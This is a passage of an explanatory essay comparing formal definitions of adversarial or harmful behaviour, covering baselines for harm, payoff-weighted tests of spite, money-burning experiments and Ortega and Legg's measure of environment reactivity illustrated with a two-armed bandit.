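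People can also disagree about what the options were. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle within eight seconds. It steers into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer had assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to react, so it gave the car only two options, doing nothing or hitting the fence. Bob says he would have avoided both if the car had alerted him. Suppose his payoff is 0 for the collision, 0.5 for the fence and 1 for no injury. Hitting the fence then scores 1 by Kosoy's formula on the manufacturer's list of options and 0.5 on Bob's, which adds alerting him. No formula can settle this dispute, because it concerns Bob's driving and what the manufacturer ought to have built.

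An assessor can avoid listing the extremes by choosing a single baseline. One candidate is inaction, which for the first trader would mean ignoring the other. This seems close to how people talk about harm, but it is often unclear what counts as inaction. If he has sent her customers every day for years, stopping could count as either inaction or a change of policy.

A second candidate for the baseline is what the actor would otherwise have done. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Against this baseline, spraying one eye counts as a benefit to Batman. This is a poor baseline for judging adversaries, since an actor with worse habits can do more harm without falling below it.

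A third candidate is the actor's absence. Yang and Parasuraman (2023), in *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, use it in work on teams of robots. They give each robot a set of needs, arranged in five levels like Maslow's pyramid of human needs. The lowest level is safety, followed by basic operation, such as energy and communication, then the robot's capabilities, its contribution to the team and its learning. If N is a robot's needs in a given state while doing a given task, another agent is

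- an *adversary* if N(with the agent present) − N(without it) > 0,
- *friendly* if the difference is negative, and
- *neutral* if it is zero.

This definition needs neither the other agent's payoffs nor a list of its options. But it judges an agent's presence, regardless of what the agent does. Yang and Parasuraman accept that an obstacle is an adversary by this definition, since a robot uses energy to avoid hitting it. They call obstacles unintentional adversaries and enemy agents intentional ones, but the formula cannot distinguish the two. An injured teammate would also be an adversary if looking after it took more than it could contribute.

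The table compares these baselines for the traders. The last two columns depend on what she would earn if the actor had no stall. This might be 9 if she got all the customers, or 4 if fewer people visited a square with only one stall.

| Actor's option | Kosoy's score | Gain or loss compared with ignoring her | Compared with his absence, if she would earn 9 | Compared with his absence, if she would earn 4 |
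|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| Ignore | 0.625 | 0 | −4 | +1 |
| Compete | 0.25 | −3 | −7 | −2 |
| Wreck | 0 | −5 | −9 | −4 |

If she would earn 9 without him, comparing against his absence makes him an adversary even while he sends her customers. Absence is the wrong baseline for judging what a party did after it arrived, though it may still be right for someone deciding whether to let another party into the market, or for a robot choosing a route.

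Yang and Parasuraman treat an encounter between two groups as a zero-sum game when each group meets their definition of an adversary to the other. This doesn't follow. When two lorries meet on a narrow road, each makes the other's task harder, but neither driver wants a crash, so their interests are far from completely opposed.

### Harm that someone else would have done

Philosophers who study harm have faced the same choice of baseline. On the most widely accepted view, an act harms someone if she would have been better off had the actor not done it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make this precise with a *default action*, which the assessor chooses. The harm is the expected value, given what actually happened, of

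max(0, her payoff under the default action − her actual payoff).

Comparing an act with what the actor could have done instead requires a causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from the values of its causes. The assessor changes the act in the model and recalculates every variable that depends on the act.

Beckers and colleagues use a *default payoff* instead of a default action. They define an act as harming someone if her payoff is below the default and if the actor's choosing that act over an available alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. They also use a broader notion of cause, which lets the assessor test whether the act was a cause while holding some other facts fixed as they actually were, even if changing the act would have changed them.

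The reason is *pre-emption*, in which one event causes a result that another would otherwise have caused. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob loses his clubs whatever Alice does, so Kosoy's score is undefined. Alice is plainly a thief, but she did no harm compared with inaction, and she is neutral by the needs-based definition.

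Both accounts of harm can reach the right verdict, that Alice harmed Bob. Eve did not steal anything. If we hold that fixed and suppose Alice had left the clubs alone, Bob would still have them. For Beckers and colleagues, Alice's theft is therefore a cause of Bob's loss, and the theft is a harm if the default is that Bob keeps his clubs. Richens and colleagues get the same result by counting only the direct effect of Alice's act on Bob and leaving out its effect on Eve.

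Richens and colleagues let the assessor decide what to hold fixed by choosing which effects to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the assessor too free to get the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that the alternative definition classes some harmless actions as harmful. They imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the second sniper fires. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so by the definition of Beckers and colleagues the officer harmed him, even though he would have died either way. A test for adversaries based on that definition would put the officer in the same class as the sniper, so it would not be much use.

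The freedom that Richens and colleagues want in choosing a baseline makes it harder to leave out motives. They compare two cases. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies quickly. The same equations describe both cases, but Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of the theft, which makes it harmful, and the total effect of the shooting, which makes it harmless. They justify this by pointing out that Alice fired precisely in order to prevent the torture, so her motive enters the definition through the choice of baseline. An assessor who ignores motives has to judge the theft and the shooting by the same rule.

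### Harm by doing nothing

Omissions cause the opposite problem, because an actor can seem to do harm merely by failing to help. Suppose Alice can either give Bob her golf clubs or keep them. If those are her only options, keeping them is the worst she can do to him, so it scores 0.

Richens and colleagues avoid this by setting Alice's default action to keeping the clubs, so she does Bob no harm by keeping them. If she worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. Beckers and colleagues likewise set the default payoff according to what Bob is entitled to expect. They add that if Bob were a professional golfer's caddy and had received new clubs every season, a golfer who stopped giving them could plausibly be said to have harmed him.

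Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend their definition to measure how much harm an act does. They take the lower of the default payoff and the payoff under the alternative, then subtract the actual payoff, counting negative results as 0. If several alternatives qualify, they use the one that gives the largest harm. In their example, Alice owes $100 for a meal where a 20% tip is customary, and the waiter's payoff is the tip divided by 100, so the default payoff is 0.2. If she has only $5 and leaves it all, she does no harm, but if she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm.

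Kosoy's score also gives Alice the maximum for leaving her last $5. But it gives her only 0.67 for leaving $20 out of $30, which places a normal tip a third of the way to hostility. Measuring against a default seems closer to what people mean by an adversary, which is someone who treats them worse than they can reasonably expect, rather than someone who is less generous than possible. But the default depends on custom or entitlement. Beckers and colleagues point out that failing to tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects tips, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. It is less attractive when the affected party is also the assessor, because she can classify almost anyone as an adversary by expecting enough of them.

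Treating inaction as the default also has a drawback. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but doctors prefer the first. The table compares the choices, assuming that a patient's responses to the disease and to each treatment are independent.

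| Doctor's choice | Patients who survive | Kosoy's score | Patients harmed, compared with no treatment | Patients harmed, compared with every option, if the default is a cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0% | 46% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Everyone who dies under treatment 1 would also have died without it, but half of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options and take a cure as the default. Of the 20% who die under treatment 1, four in five would have survived treatment 2, so the harm is 16% of all patients. They count all the deaths under treatment 2, also 20%, as harm because the treatment kills those patients before the disease can. Applying their method to a doctor who withholds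 treatment gives the 46% in the last row, since at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of the patients who die untreated.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues would answer that the default depends on the question, and for a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, the default is treatment 1. Kosoy's score uses only average payoffs, so unlike either method, it cannot distinguish a doctor who kills some patients and saves others from one who merely fails to save as many as possible.

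### Self-interest and malice score the same

None of these baselines solves the score's main problem, which is that it can't distinguish self-interest from malice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about his own payoff will inform, because informing gives him a higher payoff whatever his partner does. He scores 0, and so does a player who informs because he wants his partner to suffer and would do so even if it lowered his own payoff. Comparing their conduct with a default doesn't help, because if the partner stays silent, informing instead of staying silent lowers her payoff by 3 in both cases.

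In the trader example too, if blocking the square were impossible, competing would be the worst the actor could do to the other trader, so it would score 0 whether he did it for profit or to ruin her. Kosoy's score, the needs-based definition and both accounts of harm use only the affected party's payoffs, but the evidence that could separate greed from malice is in the actor's payoffs.

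## Telling hostility from self-interest by what the actor gives up

A trader who blocks the square loses money by doing so, and greed alone can't explain that. Rehák and colleagues built their definition around acts of this kind. They write u for the total payoff of the whole group and u_A for the actor's own payoff. An act a is adversarial if the actor had some alternative b that would have left the group much better off at little or no cost to him, or in symbols

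u(a) ≪ u(b) and u_A(a) ≲ u_A(b).

The idea comes from the economics of conflict. Rehák and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that war is wasteful, so two rational states could negotiate the same result and avoid the losses of fighting. They also cite the economist Gary Becker, who treated crime as conduct that harms society more than it benefits the criminal.

The two traders together earn 11 if the actor helps the other trader, 9 if he ignores her, 8 if he competes and 2 if he wrecks the day's trade. Wrecking is clearly adversarial, because any other option would have left the pair at least 6 better off and would have paid him more too. Competing is hard to count as adversarial, because helping would have added 3 to the total but would also have cost him 3.

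Measuring harm by the group's total payoff awkwardly implies that a pickpocket who takes £50 does no harm if he values the money as much as his victim did. Rehák and colleagues call an act *competitive* if it gives the actor a higher payoff than any other act that doesn't lower the total, so a pickpocket with no better opportunity would be a competitor. An assessor who cares about one particular victim should use that victim's payoff, not the group's, in the first condition.

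### Rational and intentional variants

Rehák and colleagues call an adversarial act *rationally* adversarial if no other option would have left the actor better off, and *irrationally* adversarial otherwise. Wrecking the day's trade is irrationally adversarial. A rational case is Kalai and Kalai's second hot-dog vendor, who gains $20 by going to the beach and costs the first vendor $300. Anyone who considers $20 a small gain must call this adversarial, although a vendor who cared only about profit would do the same. The definition therefore doesn't separate hostility from self-interest, and only its irrational variant comes close to doing so. Rehák and colleagues accept that rationally adversarial agents may be hard to pick out in a group where everyone is self-interested.

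The intentional variant depends on what the actor knows, so it is independent of the rational one. The mill owner who has never heard of the trout farm is unintentionally adversarial, but he is still rationally adversarial because using the drain would have saved him nothing. A trader who blocks the square by parking his cart badly is unintentionally and irrationally adversarial. One who blocks it knowing it will harm them both is intentionally and irrationally adversarial, which is the closest the scheme comes to malice. To apply that label, the assessor has to find out what the trader knew.

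Rehák and colleagues point out that the actor's payoff should also include his future gains. Suppose the other trader would give up her stall after one blocked day, and he would then earn 9 a day instead of 6. Blocking costs him 4 compared with competing, so he would be ahead within two days. An assessor who looked only at the blocked day's takings would mistake an investment for a sacrifice. Rehák and colleagues also describe agents who accept a loss now to bring the whole group to a better state later. The others take them for adversaries because they can't see that far ahead.

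### How much is "much"?

The definition doesn't specify what counts as "much" or "little". If the first trader ignores the other instead of helping her, he gains 1 and the pair loses 2. Whether this is adversarial depends on whether a gain of 1, a quarter of his profit that day, counts as little.

Later in 2005, the same research team revised the definition in its final report to a US Air Force office. *Advanced Agent Methods in an Adversarial Environment* (Pechoucek, 2005) requires the group's loss to be far greater than the actor's gain. It presents the older wording as a paraphrase, but the two versions aren't equivalent. A factory that saves £1 million by dumping waste, at a net cost to the group of £100 million, meets the new condition, but it meets the old one only if £1 million is a small gain.

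Comparing the loss with the gain also produces odd rankings. When a trader ignores the other, the group's loss is twice his gain. When he competes, both are 3, so competing ranks as less adversarial than ignoring, even though it leaves the other trader worse off. The ranking is even odder in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who informs on a silent partner gains 2 and costs the pair 1, while a player who informs on a partner who is also informing gains 1 and costs the pair 3. Betraying a loyal partner therefore ranks as less adversarial than refusing to be exploited by a disloyal one, because the betrayer's gain offsets part of his partner's loss in the total.

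In the first paper, Rehák and colleagues claimed that any fall in the agents' total payoff proves that someone has behaved adversarially. Their proof considered only cooperative, competitive and adversarial acts, and left out ordinary selfishness that does moderate damage. The group had to withdraw the claim, and Pechoucek says that only an *unnecessary* fall proves adversarial behaviour. Even this seems too strong, because a trader who competes with his neighbour instead of ignoring him lowers the total by 1 unnecessarily but gains 2 himself.

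The final report adds an example in which two unmanned aircraft are on a collision course. A self-interested aircraft would prefer the other to turn away but will turn if it must, while an adversarial one would rather collide. But an aircraft that prefers to collide gives up nothing by colliding. To count the collision as a sacrifice, the assessor has to measure the aircraft's payoff by something like repair costs, just as the traders' payoffs have to be measured in money.

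*Towards formal model of adversarial action in multi-agent systems* (2006), a follow-up by the same group, describes detecting adversarial acts as "severely domain dependent" and says it will discuss important drawbacks of the model. People who know the setting probably do have to choose the thresholds. They should do so before they look at the conduct, since otherwise they can pick thresholds that convict or acquit anyone.

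### One act and a whole agent

Rehák and colleagues call an agent adversarial if it has ever performed an adversarial act. Unintentional acts count, and the label is permanent. Suppose each act by a well-meaning agent has a 1% chance of being a seriously harmful mistake. The agent has a 63% chance of qualifying as adversarial after 100 acts and a 99% chance after 500. The rule would therefore distinguish agents more by how long they have been active than by whether they are hostile.

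They suggest that an assessor could count only acts within a certain period or those that affect a certain community. If the assessor looks at only the last 50 acts, the clumsy agent's chance of qualifying stops rising at about 40%, which is still far too high. The assessor would do better to compare the number of adversarial acts with the number that honest mistakes would produce. An error rate of 1% would be very unlikely to produce ten adversarial acts in 50.

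The rule is also too lenient in one respect, because it doesn't count an act as adversarial when it makes a later adversarial act inevitable. If a trader hired a carter to block the square, the rule would apparently classify only the carter as an adversary.

### Spite in biology

Biologists have a definition of hostile conduct with no reference to intentions, which they need because they apply it to bacteria as well as to birds. W. D. Hamilton classified social behaviour in the 1960s and 1970s by its effects on the *fitness* of the actor and of the recipient, meaning roughly the number of surviving offspring each produces. West, Griffin and Gardner set out the scheme in *Social Semantics* (2007):

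| Effect on the actor | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Whether an act counts as selfish or spiteful depends on its effects over a whole lifetime. If a bird injures itself driving off a neighbour and then raises more chicks on the neighbour's territory, it has been selfish, even if someone who watched only the fight would call it spiteful.

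It is not obvious how spite could evolve, since it reduces the actor's own offspring. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours a social act if

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Relatedness here means genetic similarity compared with the average in the population, so it is negative for a recipient who shares fewer of the actor's genes than average. Since a spiteful act has a negative b and a positive c, it can spread only if r is negative too.

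Small groups make r negative even without any special enmity. Suppose N unrelated animals compete for a fixed number of breeding places and each starts with a fitness of 1. If one of them pays c to reduce a rival's fitness by D, its share of the group's total fitness changes from 1/N to

(1 − c) / (N − c − D).

This is larger than 1/N if D > (N − 1)c, which is Hamilton's rule with r = −1/(N − 1). With a single rival, the harm only has to exceed the actor's own loss. With 100 rivals, it has to exceed 100 times that loss, because the other 99 also benefit without losing anything. Spite can therefore evolve where a few animals compete mainly with one another, or where the actor can direct the harm at non-relatives. Some bacteria burst and release toxins that kill other strains but not their own. In the wasp *Copidosoma floridanum*, sterile soldier larvae kill less closely related larvae growing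 in the same caterpillar. Biologists disagree about whether to call these cases spite or altruism toward the relatives who benefit.

### Putting a weight on the other party's payoff

The same kind of sum can describe choices. Suppose that the actor chooses as if he wanted to maximise

his own payoff + w × the affected party's payoff.

The weight w is positive if he acts as though he wished her well, zero if he acts as though he didn't care, and negative if he acts as though he wished her harm. The sums are 3 + 8w for helping, 4 + 5w for ignoring, 6 + 2w for competing and 2 for wrecking. The table shows the weights for which each option has the highest sum, and the option's biological name when ignoring is the baseline.

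| Actor's option | Change for the actor | Change for the affected party | Biological name | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | −1 | +3 | Altruism | 0.5 or more |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | (baseline) | None |
| Compete | +2 | −3 | Selfishness | −2 to 0.5 |
| Wreck | −2 | −5 | Spite | −2 or less |

By wrecking instead of competing, he gives up 4 to take her last 2. He gives up 2 for every unit of harm, which only a weight of −2 or below can explain. Rivalry alone can't explain it, because a trader who cared only about being ahead would have a weight of −1 and would compete.

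Competing reveals much less, since it fits mild ill will, indifference and mild goodwill. The assessor can narrow the range by watching what the actor does when competing would earn him less than ignoring her. Suppose that on a wet day competing would earn him 3.5 and ignoring her would earn him 4, with everything else unchanged. If he still competes, w must be between −0.75 and about −0.17, which indicates ill will. Even a year of profitable price cuts would be weaker evidence of hostility, because an indifferent actor would make them too.

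Changing the units changes the size of w but not its sign. If we multiply all her payoffs by 100, for example, the threshold for wrecking changes from −2 to −0.02. An assessor with no common unit for the two payoffs can therefore still conclude that wrecking shows ill will and that competing may not. Both conclusions assume that the actor knew his options and what they would lead to, so a man who simply parked his cart badly has revealed nothing about w.

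No fixed weight on her payoff makes ignoring her the best option, because either helping or competing always gives a higher weighted sum. Yet plenty of people would ignore her, and a dislike of unequal outcomes could explain why. If he subtracts three quarters of the gap between the two payoffs from his own, ignoring gives 3.25, competing 3, wrecking 0.5 and helping −0.75. So when a choice fits no weight, the assessor should suspect that the actor cares about something other than a fixed mixture of the two payoffs.

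### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists have tested whether people will accept a loss to harm a stranger. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports one of the earliest experiments, which put 116 people at Warwick University into groups of four. The players first made bets with money from the experimenters. In each group, the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet got more to bet with and then a further gift. After this, they had about £11 each, while the other two had about £6. All four could then destroy as much of the others' money as they liked. They did this anonymously and only once, and nobody could gain money from it. Depending on the session, destroying £1 cost a player 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p.

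Of these players, 62.5% burned someone's money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. A player who puts a fixed weight on other people's money will burn it only if that weight is at least as negative as the price, so burning at 2p in the pound implies a weight of −0.02 or below, and burning at 25p implies −0.25 or below. Raising the price should therefore have stopped the mildly hostile players, but the share of players who burned didn't vary with the price. The average amount burned fell only at the highest price, from about £5.60 to £3.15. If the weights were fixed, hardly any could have been between −0.02 and −0.25, which is hard to believe. The burners probably weren't trading their own money against other people's at a constant rate.

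Some players may also have given up nothing. The experimenters raised negative final balances to zero and paid everyone at least £3, so burning cost nothing for anyone who expected to lose everything. Zizzo and Oswald checked and found that about 26% of burners and 27.5% of non-burners ended with negative balances. These similar rates are only partly reassuring, because they don't show who *expected* to go bankrupt. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* used a better design, in which the experimenter picked one player at random after everyone had decided and carried out only that player's decision. A player whose burning took effect therefore could not be burned by anyone else. Almost 50% still burned, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings.

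Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed the unfair gifts. Their 40 students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, with the same expected earnings for everyone. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's income at no cost. Students kept the same partner throughout, for ten rounds in one version and eight in the other. In the eight-round version, chance also destroyed a random amount of each student's money, which let students hide most of the damage they did. They destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions when they could hide it and in 8.5% when they couldn't. In both versions, destruction jumped in the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

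Destroying money cost nothing in this game, so it wasn't spiteful in the biologists' sense. It shows only that w was zero or below, and a student whose w was exactly zero would have had no reason to choose either way. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) addressed this ambiguity with a game that was played only once and in which players had to pay to destroy money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such experiments, gives the price as one unit for every five destroyed. When chance might have destroyed the money anyway, 25.8% of the players paid, compared with 10% when it couldn't have. The rate was higher even though the chance of natural destruction made harm more expensive, since a player might have paid to destroy money that was going to disappear anyway.

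| Experiment | Price of destroying 1 unit | How often people destroyed | Weight implied by destroying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald | 0.02 to 0.25 | 62.5% of players | −0.02 or below at the lowest price, −0.25 or below at the highest |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, open | 0 | 8.5% of decisions | 0 or below |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, hidden | 0 | 39.4% of decisions | 0 or below |
| Abbink and Herrmann, open | 0.2 | 10% of players | −0.2 or below |
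| Abbink and Herrmann, hidden | 0.2 | 25.8% of players | −0.2 or below |

Later research has confirmed that the behaviour is real but has not settled how common it is. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases and destroyed 20% of the maximum possible. The rates ranged from 14% in games where people could punish those who had punished them to 60% in games designed to study feuds. In the money-destruction games, people destroyed less often when it cost them something. The paper found no sign that journals favoured studies with high rates of destruction.

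These prices are all far below the 2 per unit that the trader pays to wreck the day's trade. The experiments show that many people will do harm when the price is low, but they are weaker evidence for hostility strong enough to make someone ruin himself.

### Envy, rank and fairness

The Warwick players burned the most money from the richest members of their group. This wasn't random, since simulations of random burning produced a much weaker link between wealth and losses. Among the players who had received no gifts, about 81% of burners targeted the other three in order of wealth. The motive could be envy or a wish to make incomes more equal, and in either case the targets would change with who was ahead.

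How people got their money mattered too. Players without gifts were more inclined to burn money that others had received as gifts than money others had won by betting, while players with gifts were more inclined to burn winnings. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) reports a similar split, in which the two groups disagreed about who deserved what. Many of the burners without gifts were probably objecting to an unfair advantage, though their targets lost money all the same. With a fair division, these burners might have left everyone alone, so an assessor who classed them as spiteful would mispredict their behaviour.

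Abbink and Sadrieh's design makes it difficult to explain their results by a dislike of inequality. Students who had few advertisements to evaluate could expect to be poorer than their partners, but they didn't destroy significantly more. Abbink and Sadrieh also play down concern for rank, because people in other studies dislike being ahead as well as being behind. This argument is less convincing, because some people do like being ahead, and when two partners have equal earnings, destroying a little of the other's money is the quickest way to get ahead.

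Jeon and Mago separate the possible motives by writing a player's utility as

m + s + αd + βδd + rd,

where d is 1 if the player destroys and 0 otherwise. The player ends up with an amount of money m, and s is the value of how it compares with the other player's. The pleasure of destroying anything at all is α, the pleasure per unit of damage δ is β, and r is a response to destruction that the other player has done or seems likely to do. A weight w with the sign reversed corresponds only to β. If a player destroys because of α, raising the amount at stake won't make any difference, which might explain why so many people pay to do a small amount of damage. One choice can't separate five terms, so the experimenters have to vary one condition at a time. Sanjaya (2023), in *Antisocial behavior in experiments*, reviewed 46 studies and concluded that reducing inequity and pure spite were the main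 motives.

### Effects of the laboratory

People given a button for destroying someone else's money in a laboratory may press it because they have little else to do. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which giving people a parallel activity significantly reduced destruction. Destruction fell almost to zero when people were told that they would be reducing the group's common property instead of another person's income. Neither change affected what anyone stood to lose, so the original destroyers probably had no settled wish to harm.

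Other checks give the laboratory results more support. People destroy slightly less when they play for real rather than imaginary money, but they respond to prices and inequality in the same way. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, the supplement to the 2025 meta-analyses, gives an average destruction rate of 40% in field experiments and 27% in laboratories. But even in the field, the researcher gives people a chance to destroy money, which they would rarely have otherwise.

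More anonymity doesn't always lead people to do more harm. In an experiment in rural Namibia, 15.8% of participants destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter in person what they had chosen. The rate was 29.8% when the experimenter could identify them but the other participants couldn't, and 19.4% when neither could. If anonymity simply released a hidden wish to harm, the last rate should have been the highest.

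### Fear of being hit first

Some players destroy another player's money because they expect that player to destroy theirs. One of the favoured Warwick players wrote on a questionnaire that they had burned the others' money first because the others were certain to burn theirs. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56.3% of destroyers expected the other player to destroy their money. The remaining destroyers, about 11% of all players, paid to harm someone they expected to leave them alone.

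The simplest way to remove the fear of being attacked is to let only one player destroy the other's earnings. Jeon and Mago report an experiment in which a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. The rate of destruction was 77.8% when both players had this option and zero when only one did. In a similar experiment, about half the players attacked when both could, but only 4% did when just one could. Two other one-sided experiments found rates of 11% and 15.5%, and destroying was free in the first. Fear therefore seems to account for much of the destruction in two-sided games, though a minority of players do harm without it. An assessor who sees an actor accept a loss to harm someone should first check whether the actor had reason to expect an attack.

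## Testing whether the harm follows the other party's choices

An assessor who doesn't know an actor's payoffs can't weigh what he gave up, but can still watch what happens when the affected party changes her behaviour. Suppose a courier keeps losing parcels on the north road, so she uses the south road for a month. If potholes were shaking parcels off her van, the south road should be as safe as before. If thieves were taking the parcels, they will probably move to the south road too.

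Ortega and Legg's β measures this kind of response. The environment reacts to the agent's *private strategy*, the probabilities with which she chooses her actions, and β is positive if the reaction helps her and negative if it hurts her. An environment is indifferent if it behaves the same way whatever her strategy, even if it does her a lot of harm. Ortega and Legg suggest that a reactive environment might know her strategy from past experience or by "spying" on her, and their model is the same in either case.

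### The model

The model describes a game that the two sides play once. If the agent does x and the environment does z, her payoff is U(x, z). Each side has a *prior* strategy Q, which it would use if it knew nothing about the other, and ends up with a *posterior* strategy P. A single quantity connects the two sides:

J = E[U(x, z)] − (1/α) D(P(x)‖Q(x)) − (1/β) D(P(z)‖Q(z)).

The first term is her average payoff under the posterior strategies. The other two are penalties based on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

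D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)).

The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same, and it grows as P gives more weight to actions that are rare under Q. Theories of cautious choice use the same divergence as a penalty.

The numbers α and β set how strongly each side reacts. The agent has a positive α and tries to make J as large as possible. The environment does the same if β is positive, but tries to make J small if β is negative. When β is negative, the last term is added to J instead of subtracted, so departing from the prior still works against the environment's aim. The penalty for departing shrinks as β moves away from zero in either direction. At β = 0 the environment keeps to its prior.

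For any strategy the agent might use, the environment's best response is

P(z) = Q(z) e^(βU(z)) / N,

where U(z) is her average payoff if the environment does z, and N makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative β therefore takes probability away from the actions that are good for her and gives it to those that are bad for her. Her own best response has the same form, with α in place of β.

At an equilibrium, each strategy is the best response to the other. Ortega and Legg use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that an equilibrium always exists, because small changes in the strategies produce small changes in the best responses. At equilibrium, βU(z) − log(P(z)/Q(z)) is the same for every action the environment might take. There is only one equilibrium if β is negative, but there may be several if β is positive, just as two friends who want to meet can settle on either of two cafés.

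### A machine with two arms

Ortega and Legg illustrate the definition with a two-armed *bandit*, a kind of slot machine. In each round, the machine hides a reward behind one of its arms. The player pulls an arm and gets a payoff of 1 if she finds the reward and 0 if she doesn't. The machine's prior probabilities are 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2.

If she tosses a fair coin to choose an arm, she has the same chance of winning wherever the reward is. The machine can't help or hurt her by moving it, so it keeps to its prior and she wins half the time whatever β is. But if she always pulls arm 1, the best-response formula puts the reward there with probability

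0.4e^β / (0.4e^β + 0.6).

At β = −1 this is about 0.20. A strongly hostile machine would never put the reward behind arm 1, but at β = −1 the penalty for avoiding arm 1 entirely outweighs the benefit. J is 0.29 at the best response, 0.40 if the machine keeps to its prior, and 0.51 if it never uses arm 1.

The table shows her average payoff per round against the four machines in Ortega and Legg's example.

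| Machine | β | Coin toss | Always arm 1 | Always arm 2 | Half the rounds on each arm, in two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Suppose one player tosses a coin each round to choose an arm, and another pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. Both use each arm about equally often, but only the second is predictable, so a difference in their winnings shows that the machine responds to predictability. A player should be as predictable as possible if the machine is friendly and randomise if it is adversarial, though not necessarily evenly. If she can react without limit and β is −1, then at equilibrium she pulls arm 1 about 30% of the time and the reward is equally likely to be behind either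 arm.

Ortega and Legg calculated these responses from the formula and then simulated 1,000 rounds for each strategy. The simulation illustrates the definition, but it can't show that real opponents behave this way, because the formula produced the data.

### Turning the example into a test

An assessor can estimate β by comparing log-odds. The *log-odds* of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). In the example, if the player tosses a coin, the log-odds that the reward is behind arm 1 are log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. If she always pulls arm 1, the formula gives −0.41 + β, so subtracting the first figure from the second leaves β.

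The assessor should compare where the reward was, not how much she won. With an indifferent machine, she wins an average of 0.5 per round when she tosses a coin to choose an arm and 0.4 when she always pulls arm 1, so her winnings fall even though the machine hasn't responded to her choices. Exactly one of the two arms has the reward each round, so she can tell which one it was from whether she won or lost.

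Suppose she plays 500 rounds with the coin and 500 on arm 1. If β is −1, the reward should be behind arm 1 in about 200 rounds of the first set and 98 of the second. Chance typically moves these counts by only about 10, so a gap of 100 can hardly be an accident. With n rounds in each set and probabilities p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

√[1/(n p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(n p₂(1 − p₂))].

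With 500 rounds in each set this is 0.14, and the 95% range for β runs from about −1.3 to −0.7.

With only 20 rounds in each set, the expected counts are 8 and 4. An indifferent machine would produce a drop of four or more about 13% of the time. The standard error rises to 0.72, and the 95% range runs from about −2.4 to 0.4, so the assessor can't rule out indifference or even mild friendliness. She needs about 80 rounds in each set to detect a β of −1 four times in five with a 5% false-alarm rate.

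She can do better by comparing "always arm 1" with "always arm 2", which shifts the log-odds by 2β. About 20 rounds on each arm would then be enough for the same reliability. The shorter test is also cheaper, because she loses money by being predictable against an adversary. Against a machine with β = −1, she would lose about 150 rewards over 500 rounds on arm 1 compared with tossing a coin, but only about 9 over 20 rounds on each arm. These figures assume that the machine responds to her new strategy at once. If it takes 50 rounds to respond, the short test will find nothing.

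The placement might also change for a reason unrelated to her choices. If she tosses a coin in June and pulls arm 1 in July, and the machine's owner changes its settings on 1 July, the machine will seem to have responded to her. She can guard against this by dividing the rounds into short blocks and choosing the strategy for each block at random.

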